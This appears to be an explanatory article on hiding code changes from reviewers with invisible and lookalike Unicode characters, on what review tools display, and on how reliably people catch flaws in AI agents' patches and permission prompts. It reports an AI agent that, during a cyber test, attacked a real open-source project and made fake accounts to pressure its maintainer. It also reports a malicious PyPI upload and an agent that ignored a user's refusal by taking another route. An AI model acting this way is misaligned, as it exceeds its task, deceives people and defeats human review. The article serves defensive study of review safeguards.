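In Python, a space of this kind between two tokens causes an error, so whoever first ran the program would notice the mistake. But Python accepts the space inside quoted text, where it could cause a bug as puzzling as the Russian-speaking programmer's.

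Accidents like these also give attackers an excuse. A bidirectional control character in an English-only project used to be hard to explain innocently, but now the person who submitted the patch can blame the agent. If the character has no purpose in the project, the author can remove it and resubmit the patch, and the reviewer doesn't need to decide whether the excuse is true.

### An agent that attacks on its own initiative

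The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models, including their ability to break into computer systems. On 28 July 2026, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found it had opened a malicious pull request on a real open-source project.

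The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model, and its task was to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Nobody had asked it to attack outsiders. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

AISI had run the challenge 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes AISI's finding that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

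The maintainer refused the pull request, and AISI has found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Human review worked here, despite the fake accounts. But we can't tell from one refusal how often review would work, particularly against an agent that made its code look more harmless.

The fake accounts were an attempt to influence the maintainer's judgement, which is a different problem from code that is misrepresented on screen. The pull request is not known to have contained hidden characters. In principle, the agent could have used them to make the code display misleadingly, since researchers have published the techniques and the models can write code in all the languages concerned. There is no public evidence that this or any other agent has done so unprompted.

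For the test, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous behaviour. It says the public does not get the models in this form. AISI later replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. It is therefore hard to attribute the original behaviour to a belief that the project was only part of the exercise.

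Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays. Their output also more often described the situation as a test, so the improvement may not carry over fully to real work. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct of Mythos 5 "a severe form of dishonesty".

In a separate incident, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. Across the incidents it investigated, Anthropic repeatedly found recklessness in pursuit of a task and a tendency to dismiss evidence that the model was on the real internet. The PyPI incident isn't known to have involved hidden characters either. Publishing on PyPI doesn't require a stranger's approval, so the agent had no reviewer to deceive at that stage.

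After its own incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, iTnews reports. Searching agent-written code for hidden characters would be technically much simpler, because investigators could compare code points without judging what an agent was trying to do. But a match alone wouldn't prove intent, so they would still need the record of the agent's work to tell a deliberate character from a copied or accidental one.

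## Checking whether the review screen reveals the change

In May 2025, Daniel Stenberg reported a test in which no reviewer or automated check flagged a one-letter change submitted to curl, the widely used data transfer program whose development he leads. James Fuller, a contributor, had replaced one letter of a web address with a lookalike in a large cleanup of some scripts. He revealed the substitution later in a presentation.

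Stenberg then reproduced the trick on GitHub with an Armenian letter that looks like a Latin g. heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* reports that the diff marked the text as changed, but the old and new versions looked the same. A reviewer can see from the diff's colours that something on the line has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters.

Lines like this often have a harmless explanation, such as a deleted space at the end of the line. Microsoft's *How various git diff viewers represent file encoding changes in pull requests* (2024) describes another, a file saved in a different encoding, and warns that what review tools show "might not be what actually changed". A reviewer who has seen many harmless examples has little reason to investigate the next one, especially in the middle of a cleanup. Stenberg also pointed out that a competent attacker would combine the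 substitution with a real fix. The line would then have an obvious reason to be marked as changed.

This was a single staged case in one project, and the patch came from someone the team knew. Stenberg doesn't say how many people read the patch or how long they spent on it. The test also didn't include a visible fault for comparison, so the same reviewers might have missed an ordinary misspelling in the address. The test shows that an experienced team can miss a lookalike in a real review, but not how often that happens. Curl has since added an automated check for unexpected characters.

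### What editors and code hosts displayed in 2021

In October 2021 Boucher and Anderson tried their examples in ten code editors and on the code hosts GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where projects store code and review patches. They used Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. All three hosts displayed the reordered code as an attacker would want in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. Safari put the text in the wrong order, so a reviewer using it might have noticed something odd on a page that looked fine to a colleague using Chrome.

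The editors varied more. Visual Studio Code and Atom showed the deceptive version on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. Eclipse showed it on macOS and Ubuntu but garbled the line on Windows. Sublime Text ignored the control characters and left the code in its stored order, while IntelliJ made the characters visible.

Nearly every tool tested failed to reveal homoglyphs. The only exceptions were Eclipse and Vim on Windows, where the Cyrillic letter was missing or badly drawn. This was probably a display fault rather than a defence, since both programs drew the letter normally on the other systems.

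Several of these products changed after the disclosure, so the results are now mostly out of date. They still matter to anyone who relies on a second reviewer, because two people looking at the same patch may see different things. Boucher and Anderson add that an attacker could test different versions in the tools a target uses, then submit the one with the least visible effect.

### What the main tools show now

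Reordered text got most of the attention in 2021, and all the main review tools now reveal the control characters that cause it. The tools are much less consistent at revealing the other two classes.

| Tool | Reordered text | Homoglyphs | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Warning in the diff and the file view | No warning in the diff in 2023; fix promised in May 2025 | Warning in the file view since May 2025; no warning in the diff in 2023 |
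| GitLab | Small marker in the diff | No warning in the diff in 2023 | No warning in the diff in 2023 |
| Bitbucket | Code point shown in the diff | No warning in the diff in 2023 | No warning in the diff in 2023 |
| Gitea | Warning in the diff and the file view | Warning in the diff and the file view | Warning in the diff and the file view |
| Visual Studio Code | Highlighted in the editor | Highlighted in the editor if they resemble basic English characters | Uncommon ones highlighted in the editor |

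In *Unicode tricks in pull requests*, Müller (2023) put one example of each class into a pull request on each of the three large code hosts. Every host flagged the reordered text, but none flagged a Cyrillic letter in the word "password" or the Korean filler character. Müller makes a competing review tool and so had an interest in finding gaps, but he published the test cases, and a team can run them to see what its own review page shows today.

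GitHub's first warning dates from October 2021. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* refers only to a file's contents, but Müller found that the warning also worked in a pull request. The warning explained the attack and had a button to switch between the deceptive display and the stored order. This is a good design because reviewers can see both versions without leaving the page.

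The second warning, from May 2025, covers hidden text more generally. GitHub again refers to a file's contents and doesn't mention diffs or list the characters that trigger the warning. In OpenSourceMalware's example of a GlassWorm patch, a GitHub diff showed thousands of invisible characters as an empty string, though GitHub may have shown a warning elsewhere. Anyone reviewing on GitHub should therefore open the full file as well as the diff, particularly if an agent will later read that file as instructions.

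Neither warning would have helped curl, since a lookalike letter is visible. Stenberg complained that GitHub had barely responded when he raised the problem. On the day he published his account, GitHub told him it was treating the matter as a security issue and working on a fix. Both of GitHub's announcements are older than that promise, so they don't show whether GitHub has kept it. Until a team has tested its own review page, it shouldn't take the lack of a warning on GitHub as evidence that no letters have been swapped for lookalikes.

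GitLab treated the misleading display as a flaw in its own product. OSV's *CVE-2021-39908* (2022), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, rates the flaw as high severity and covers both merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) and the file view. GitLab fixed it in versions 14.2.6, 14.3.4 and 14.4.1. Many organisations run their own copy of GitLab, and reviewers will still see the old display if their organisation has never updated its copy.

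Even with the fix, GitLab's marker is easy to misunderstand. Müller found that GitLab added a single symbol to the line and left the code in its deceptive order. The explanation appeared only when he held the mouse pointer over the symbol. He thought a reader who didn't do this might mistake the symbol for a character missing from the font.

Evidence conflicts on whether GitLab warns reviewers about lookalike characters (homoglyphs). Boucher and Anderson write that it now displays potential homoglyphs as well as control characters, but Müller saw no warning about them in a later test. GitLab's *Class*, a documentation page for the site's own code, fits his result because it lists search patterns for bidirectional control characters and unusual spaces, but none for lookalikes. Until someone repeats Müller's test, it is the better guide to what a reviewer sees.

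Those two patterns also miss many characters. The pattern for spaces would match the narrow no-break spaces that OpenAI's models put into their answers, but neither pattern would match the Korean filler or the variation selectors that GlassWorm used.

Bitbucket replaces each control character with a visible label giving its code point, so in Müller's test the line appeared in the order that the computer follows. Atlassian, which makes Bitbucket, confirmed in September 2025 that Bitbucket still displays and highlights these characters, including in pull requests. On a computer, hovering over one shows a warning that it could hide malicious code. The mobile apps highlight the character but don't show the warning, which is a small reason not to approve patches on a phone.

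Gitea, a code host that organisations can run themselves, has the widest coverage of the hosts here. *Add warning for BIDI characters in page renders and in diffs*, by Thornton, Morgan and colleagues, added a warning for reordered text and a button to reveal the hidden characters. In 2022, Thornton's *Switch Unicode Escaping to a VSCode-like system* rewrote the detection to follow Visual Studio Code's rules for invisible characters and lookalikes. The new rules apply in both diffs and the file view. According to heise online, Gitea's message for a lookalike is "This line has ambiguous unicode characters".

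That message would probably have been enough at curl. Stenberg said he would like more detail, but that a warning like Gitea's would make him download the code and investigate before accepting it.

Whether Gitea gives the warning can depend on the language in which the reader is using the site, because Thornton's code uses that language to choose its list of lookalikes. This makes sense, since Russian readers don't want a warning about every Cyrillic letter, but it also means that reviewers using the site in Russian and in English could get different warnings about the same line.

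Smaller review tools have added similar warnings. Review Board's *Add a code safety checker for some trojan source code attacks* (2022) describes a banner above any diff that contains reordered text or zero-width spaces. After the curl test, daniel-developer asked the developers of OneDev, a code host, for a warning like Gitea's (*Detecting malicious unicode in merge requests*), and they closed the request as fixed. Small teams can evidently add a warning to the diff, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the gaps on the large hosts.

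### Opening the file in an editor

Both of GitHub's announcements advise people to open a suspicious file in an editor that shows hidden characters, such as Visual Studio Code. This is sound advice for most source code. Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) introduced default highlighting for uncommon invisible characters and for characters that people could confuse with ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and symbols.

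According to the same release notes, the feature can't detect every deception. Detection depends partly on the user's font and language settings, and the editor uses rules of thumb to identify lookalike characters. Users can also turn the highlighting off or exclude particular characters, so a reviewer should check the settings before relying on a screen with no highlights.

By default, that release of Visual Studio Code excluded documents in Markdown, a simple text-formatting syntax, from highlighting. Many rules files for coding agents are written in Markdown, so a reviewer who followed GitHub's advice and opened a flagged rules file in the editor could have found nothing highlighted and concluded that the file was safe.

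Visual Studio Code also has a stricter Restricted Mode for folders that the user has not marked as trusted. Its developers recommend this mode for reviewing source code. It highlights every character outside ASCII, so in a project written in English it would expose a Cyrillic letter or a Korean filler without anyone having to decide which characters are suspicious. But maintainers probably marked their own project as trusted long ago, so they would need to open the patch in a separate, untrusted folder to benefit.

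Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* shows a file infected with GlassWorm in Visual Studio Code, where the security company says the hidden code is invisible. The code is clearly visible in a hex editor, which displays the stored bytes as numbers. This seems inconsistent with Visual Studio Code's default setting, which highlights uncommon invisible characters, and Endor Labs doesn't explain the discrepancy. The highlighting may have been off, or the editor may not have counted variation selectors as uncommon, since they have legitimate uses in emoji and East Asian text.

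Vim, a text editor popular with experienced programmers, also hides the variation selectors GlassWorm relies on, as Iñiguez Goia (2026) reported in *vim does not display unicode variation selectors*. In 2021 Vim was one of the better editors for reordered text, because by default it displays control characters as code points and doesn't reorder the line. But according to a contributor to the Vim discussion *Add mitigations for attacks that use unicode steganography*, it treats variation selectors as zero-width marks attached to the preceding character and discards them before drawing anything, so changing the font wouldn't help.

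The contributor suggests displaying these characters as codes, probably as an option because they have legitimate uses. For now, someone who switched to Vim after reading about *Trojan Source* would have good protection against reordered text but none against GlassWorm's hidden text.

### Whether anyone heeds the warnings

A warning protects a project only if the reviewer notices it and acts on it. The announcements from the code hosts and editors cite no user study of whether reviewers do either. Boucher and Anderson doubt that most developers would investigate odd colours, but they did not measure this.

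The makers of these tools have had to design them without such evidence. In August 2023, *Make confusable character warning less jarring* (Vasilopoulos and delvh, 2023) toned down Gitea's warning because it annoyed people who didn't need it. Vasilopoulos and delvh wrote that they were assuming this wouldn't necessarily increase the risk to people who did need it. They may be right, since people tend to ignore a warning that is usually wrong, but a quieter warning is also easier to miss. Only a test with real reviewers could show which effect is larger.

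People's annoyance was understandable. One user found that Gitea flagged the curly quotation marks in an ordinary text file, and asked how to turn the warning off. Forgejo's developers, whose code host grew out of Gitea, had similar complaints. Forgejo's *[FEAT] Enable ambiguous character detection in configured contexts* lists harmless characters in comments among the false positives and says that the software always flags some characters from certain languages. Detection also took twice as long as syntax colouring.

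Forgejo addressed this in February 2024 by letting administrators turn off detection in some places and keep it in others. Its developers said detection matters most in diffs. This is a sensible compromise, because people read old files far more often than they approve changes, and new characters get in only through approved changes. But administrators can also turn detection off in diffs, or everywhere, so reviewers on Gitea or Forgejo need to know how their site is set up before they trust a page without warnings.

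In its first announcement, GitHub says people can ignore the warning if their use of the characters is intentional and not malformed. The author of a patch may know whether the use was intentional, but a reviewer usually doesn't, and can more easily judge whether the project needs the character at all.

### Clues without a warning

When the review page gives no warning, reviewers have to rely on oddities in the display, such as wrong colours or a jumping cursor, which can reveal reordered text. In Müller's example, the word "return" appeared to be inside a comment but had the wrong colour for one, and selecting the line with the mouse had strange results. Odd cursor or selection behaviour mainly helps reviewers who already suspect a particular line.

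These clues offer little help with a homoglyph. Whether they reveal the Korean filler depends on the font. Müller found that some fixed-width fonts draw it as an ordinary space, which leaves visible gaps inside what should be a single comparison symbol. In other fonts, he wrote, the illusion is perfect. Choosing a font that shows the gap is easy, but a reviewer can't rely on a clue that disappears when the font changes.

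A line marked as changed that looks the same as before is a stronger clue, because the software found the difference by comparing the stored text, which doesn't depend on the font or on any list of suspicious characters. GitLab's *Highlight zero-width space changes* reports a harmless case in which someone had removed a zero-width space from the start of a line in a file that describes an app. The diff displayed two lines that looked identical, one removed and one added. The standard `git diff` command did the same, but `git commit -v` displayed the character's code.

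If the patch had added the invisible space instead of removing it, the diff would have looked the same with the colours reversed. The reviewer can't use this clue to tell a repair from an attack, but it is a good reason to check the stored characters. The clue appears only when the diff shows the old and new lines side by side and nothing else in them has changed.

Large rearrangements also remove the clue. Müller tested a patch that moved a login check into a separate function and altered one part of it. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket all displayed the old block as deleted and the new one as added, so the reviewer had to compare them by eye. The alteration was in plain text, but a lookalike letter in the same place would be much harder to find, since even a careful comparison might not reveal it.

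Reformatting has a similar effect. Another of Müller's patches split a long condition over several lines and reversed a test of whether an account had expired. GitHub and GitLab compare code line by line, so the new line breaks obscured the one change that mattered. Bitbucket could compare word by word, which made the reversed test easy to spot. An agent asked to tidy a file can easily move and reformat a lot of code at once. A reviewer can reasonably ask for the tidying as a separate patch, so that any change in behaviour appears in its own diff.

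Some reviewers read a large pull request one commit at a time to keep it manageable. Müller warns that they can miss changes made while merging the project's main branch into the patch's branch, because those changes belong to the merge and not to any ordinary commit. The complete diff includes them, so reviewers who work commit by commit should still read it, or inspect the merges too, before they approve.

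### The approval dialogs of coding agents

Boucher and Anderson tested editors and code hosts, and Müller tested pull requests, so we can't assume their results apply to the dialogs in which coding agents ask for permission. Some agents run in a terminal and others in a panel beside the editor, and either may display hidden characters differently from the editor's main window. Highlighting that a user has turned on in the editor may therefore not apply to the agent's requests.

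The dialog may also omit relevant information. Researchers who examined tool approvals in July 2026 found that what the dialog shows can differ from what the model receives, so approving a tool there doesn't establish which instructions the agent will get from it. The user can still inspect the files that the agent later changes, using a screen they have tested to see how it handles hidden characters.

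## Estimating what people catch when the code is displayed faithfully

If a review page displays every hidden character, a patch designed to deceive the eye becomes an ordinary faulty patch, and stopping it depends on how well people find ordinary faults. Faithful display alone can at best restore detection to that level, though a warning that also points to the offending line might do slightly better.

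Reviewers miss many flaws even when the code is displayed faithfully. In two experiments, mostly with working developers, between 3% and 65% of reviewers found a planted security flaw without being told to look for one. The rate depended heavily on the flaw. Studies of AI-written code are newer, and most measure something other than detection, such as how often people approve a patch or which of two patches they prefer.

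### Experiments with planted flaws

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known flaws of three kinds. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so they may have found more partly because they were readier to report anything that looked odd. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, cite this experiment as evidence that manual review is relatively ineffective.

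Their own experiment is closer to everyday review because the participants did not know it was about security. Each of the 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection flaw, which many programmers learn about early. The code pasted a user's text straight into a database command, so a user could add their own commands. The other 66 reviewed a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from a failure to check input, and the reviewers had all the code they needed to find them.

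The injection flaw was much easier to find. Of the 80 reviewers who had it in their code, 52 (65%) reported it, while only 14 (21%) of the other 66 reported the unchecked number. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the injection flaw and seven more found the unchecked number. The remaining 60 still did not find the flaw in about 140 lines of code.

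The researchers also planted an ordinary bug in the code to see whether participants were taking the task seriously, and about half found it. Eight of those who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. Reviewers who find one mistake in a patch can evidently stop looking for others.

Many who found the flaw only after the warning said they had needed a reminder to think about security. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether such a reminder would help from the start. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. This time everyone's code had the same two flaws. The program wrote the user's email address and password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, which attackers have long been able to break.

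Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, one found the password in the log and seven found the use of MD5. The person who found the password worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about this mistake. A second group of 41 people received the same code, a definition of a vulnerability, and a request to focus on security. Of these, 19 found the password in the log and 25 found the use of MD5.

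| Flaw | What reviewers had been told | Found it |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Nothing about security | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| SQL injection | After a warning that the code had a flaw | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number | Nothing about security | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Unchecked number | After a warning that the code had a flaw | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password in the log | Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) |
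| Password in the log | To focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 | Nothing about security | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| MD5 | To focus on security | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The instruction roughly tripled the share of people who found MD5. Braz and her colleagues describe it as making detection eight times more likely, but that figure refers to the odds and exaggerates the change if read as a proportion. Tripling the share is still a large effect for a couple of sentences, and it suggests that many reviewers have the necessary knowledge but aren't using it.

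Checklists did not measurably improve detection. One group of 35 had the same instruction plus a list of 22 security questions, and another group of 41 had a list of only seven, all relevant to the code under review. In both groups, 46% found the log flaw, the same share as with the instruction alone. For MD5, 57% found the flaw with the long list and 68% with the short one, neither significantly different from the 61% who found it without a list. The short list was about as good as a checklist could be, since the researchers wrote it knowing what was wrong with the code. A longer review form therefore probably won't solve the problem.

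The results without instructions are probably the better guide to ordinary reviews. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 practitioners. When first asked what kinds of issue they looked for in a review, only nine mentioned security, but once the survey had brought it up, 111 said they always considered it. Most of the respondents worked on software for which security matters, so a lack of need doesn't fully explain the low figure. It's also unclear whether a standing instruction would keep its effect. The participants in the experiment read theirs once, just before a single review, while someone who sees the same sentence above every patch may soon stop reading it.

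### Reviewing code that an AI has just written

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 14 professional developers about security and then watched them work with an AI assistant. The developers chose from tasks such as building a page where users update their profiles or fixing a bug that mixed up users' uploads. The task descriptions did not mention security. Despite the interview, none of the developers mentioned it in their opening requests to the assistant.

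Two of the 14 developers caught security problems that the task had not mentioned, but only one did so by reading the code. That developer saw that the profile page accepted any user number sent with a request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other finished the task and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it listed some that the developer admitted not having thought of.

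This result can't be compared with the detection rates from the earlier experiments because the researchers did not plant the same flaw in everyone's code. The participants also had at most five years' experience, and the assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model. One participant said he was satisfied with his result for the study but wouldn't have been at work. Still, the participants had good reason to think about security and mostly did not act on it. Bappy and colleagues argue that AI assistance shifts thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it. If so, more now depends on review, and the experiments with planted flaws give little reason to rely on it.

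*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, November 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 111 master's students and 14 professionals reviewed four real vulnerabilities, each with two proposed repairs. AI models had written all the repairs, and each one compiled and passed the relevant tests. Participants chose the repair they considered more suitable. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two, and let them choose again. The experiment did not directly test whether people recognise bad AI patches.

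Most participants ignored the label, but some switched to the repair with the human label, and a few admitted the prejudice. Because participants were choosing between two workable repairs, the experiment measures preference and not how many would have spotted a flawed repair. Apart from correctness, they favoured repairs that came with a clear explanation of how they removed the vulnerability, kept the program's existing behaviour and looked easy to install. An agent can explain a bad patch as clearly as a good one, so a reviewer persuaded mainly by the explanation has learned little about the code.

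Developers report that AI-written code is hard to review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half (51%) found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 55% had trouble with large changes or changes to several files. Only 2% said that reviewing such code was generally not challenging. Most (69%) said that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. Only 56% said that they inspected diffs when reviewing an agent's work, so a better diff view might make no difference for the others.

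These studies do not show that AI authorship makes a flaw harder to see, because none of them compared how well reviewers find the same flaw in human-written and AI-written code. The more obvious difficulty is the amount of code. A reviewer in the experiments by Braz and her colleagues had one patch of about 150 lines to review, while someone supervising several agents may receive that much every few minutes.

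### What happens to real pull requests

Field studies can show what reviewers do when no researcher is watching, but nobody knows how many flaws the patches contained. Their findings conflict on whether human review of agents' work is getting better or worse.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked pull requests in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for pull requests written by people. Developers seem to have merged agents' work unread for a time and then returned to their usual habits.

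The reviews were less thorough in other respects. Projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's and discussed them less, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

How worrying this is depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents' pull requests receive more independent review than people's in the first case and less in the second. For detecting a manipulation, the developer is probably somewhere between the two. They didn't type the code, so they can read it afresh, but they chose the task, perhaps watched the agent struggle with it, and want it finished.

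Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that people become more lenient with practice. Their data covered 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. In the rest, reviewers asked for changes or only left comments, so these figures are much lower than the share of pull requests that projects eventually merged.

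Yu and colleagues put more emphasis on a larger rise, from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last, when they ordered all reviews by how many the reviewer had already done. The smaller figure is safer because it compares each person with themselves. In the larger comparison, people who review a great deal may supply a disproportionate share of the late reviews.

Reviewers may have become more lenient because the agents had improved, or because reviewers had learned when to trust the agents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They favor habit as the explanation because the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also need fewer comments. The strongest evidence against a general decline in standards is that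 approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

Agarwal and colleagues present their result as the opposite of this one, but both can be true. A project can ensure that someone reviews every patch while each reviewer looks less closely. That would make it harder to judge what an approval is worth, because the records would show more review even though each review meant less.

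Acceptance rates are no easier to interpret. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison across 157 open-source projects in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with Claude Code and 91.0% of those written by people. The paper's own analysis identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among about 33,600 from five agents. Projects merged these less often than the agents' other pull requests and took longer to decide on them.

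They interpret this as closer scrutiny, and it may well be. But rejection was more strongly associated with complicated patches and wordy descriptions than with security topics, and a pull request can wait a long time without anyone reading it. Reviewers may have been put off by tiresome patches without finding anything wrong with them.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct field evidence on accepted flaws. The researchers used a stricter filter to select 675 security-related pull requests from the same collection of agents' work. Projects had merged 52.4% of them and closed 32.4% without merging, and the rest were still open. The researchers scanned the code before and after each change with Semgrep, a program that searches for known insecure patterns. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change introduced at least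 one new alert.

The researchers' breakdown by outcome implies that alerts appeared in 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (about 14%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (about 13%). If reviewers had been rejecting patches because of flaws like these, a noticeably higher share of the rejected group should have had them. Reviewers seem to have decided mostly on other grounds. Rabbi and colleagues found that projects often rejected pull requests because the discussion had gone quiet or tests were missing.

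A scanner's alert isn't a proven vulnerability, and reviewers may have rightly dismissed some of these alerts. The scan also counts a patch with one alert the same as a patch with dozens, and reviewers rejected the patch with the most alerts, 109. So the result doesn't prove that reviewers let 14% of dangerous patches through, but it gives no sign that they were more likely to reject patches with alerts than patches without them.

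One of the strongest predictors of acceptance in that study was the submitter's earlier success rate in the same project. Relying on that record is a sensible shortcut when contributors are honest and only make mistakes, but it protects much less against someone using a stolen account, as the GlassWorm attackers did, because the thief inherits the good record.

### How people answer permission requests

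People pay even less attention to requests from an agent that is still working than to patches. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Its earlier figure, repeated in Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (2026), was 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving after many approvals.

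A high approval rate alone isn't evidence of fatigue. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. The only way to find out how people respond to the rare dangerous request is to plant one. Anthropic did this in its test with paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused it.

According to the website Hyrax, testers in the same test blocked roughly 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This drop is consistent with fatigue, which a user who has been approving requests all afternoon should probably take seriously. But about five out of six testers approved the command while they were still fresh, so fatigue can't account for most of the failures. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts would therefore help only a little, unless fewer prompts also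 changed how people thought about each one.

Users behave differently when an agent shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of these plans, according to the same report. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex. This is probably partly right, but people can also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way. It is easier to have a preference about the overall approach than about a single command in the middle of someone else's work.

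Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's other actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant. The kinds of action included reading files that contain secrets, running destructive commands and accessing the internet.

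Respondents who knew about the danger did not report being more careful either. Among those aware of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the other respondents. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after they controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Inspecting diffs was one of the few habits associated with more care, for four of the seven kinds of action. The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern, because the survey relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and suspected bots.

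*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One practitioner refused several requests, watched the agent continue another way, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

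A prompt can also display a command accurately but give the user little idea of what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the file `setup.py` contains, so the user is approving code that the prompt doesn't show. Because the paper examines only reports of damage, it can't establish how often prompts work as intended.

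### From planted mistakes to sabotage

Nearly all of this evidence is about accidental flaws or imitations of them. The researchers who planted an unchecked number or an outdated password method were copying mistakes that programmers make, not trying to outwit reviewers. A saboteur can choose which flaw to plant, and would have no reason to choose SQL injection, which two thirds of reviewers find. The lower detection rates in the experiments are therefore a better guide to deliberate sabotage than the average. Even those rates may be too high, because a saboteur can also choose the timing, the size of the patch and the explanation that comes with it.

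On the other hand, sabotage often leaves traces that an honest mistake does not. The GlassWorm patches needed visible code to unpack the hidden text, and the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test surrounded its pull request with fake accounts. A maintainer can find such circumstances strange without understanding the flaw. Hidden characters, once displayed, also stand out more than an unchecked number, which looks like thousands of other lines. A reviewer can object to them without working out what they do.

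For this reason, people could catch revealed manipulations more often than the experiments suggest, particularly if a warning points to them. After the first review, Braz and her colleagues warned reviewers only that a flaw existed somewhere, and a quarter of those who had missed it then found it. A mark on the line itself should be easier to act on, but this is a guess, because none of the experiments described here measured it. The curl reviewers who missed a swapped letter in a web address had no such mark.

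The difference between a laboratory task and daily work is harder to correct for because it affects the results in both directions. Participants in the experiments reviewed unfamiliar code, could not ask its author anything, and had nothing to lose if they missed a flaw. A maintainer knows what the project is supposed to do and can run the patch, which should make real reviewers better than the participants at catching flaws.

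But the experiments also selected for patience. In the 2021 experiment, 146 of the 472 people who opened the first page provided usable reviews, and in the 2022 experiment, 150 of 522 did. Those who gave up were perhaps the kind of people who would also skim a patch when busy. Those who stayed had a short piece of code to review and no other reviews waiting. In daily work, reviewers have less time and more interruptions. In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, while people who had been interrupted for longer were less likely to find it.

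Older field research on human-written code does not resolve this. Braz and her colleagues cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs, and other work linking more reviews and reviewers to better security. A study of Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, contradicted these findings. Another found that only about 1% of Chromium's review comments concerned potential security flaws. Projects that review more may also do other things well, so even the favourable results don't show how many flaws review itself caught.

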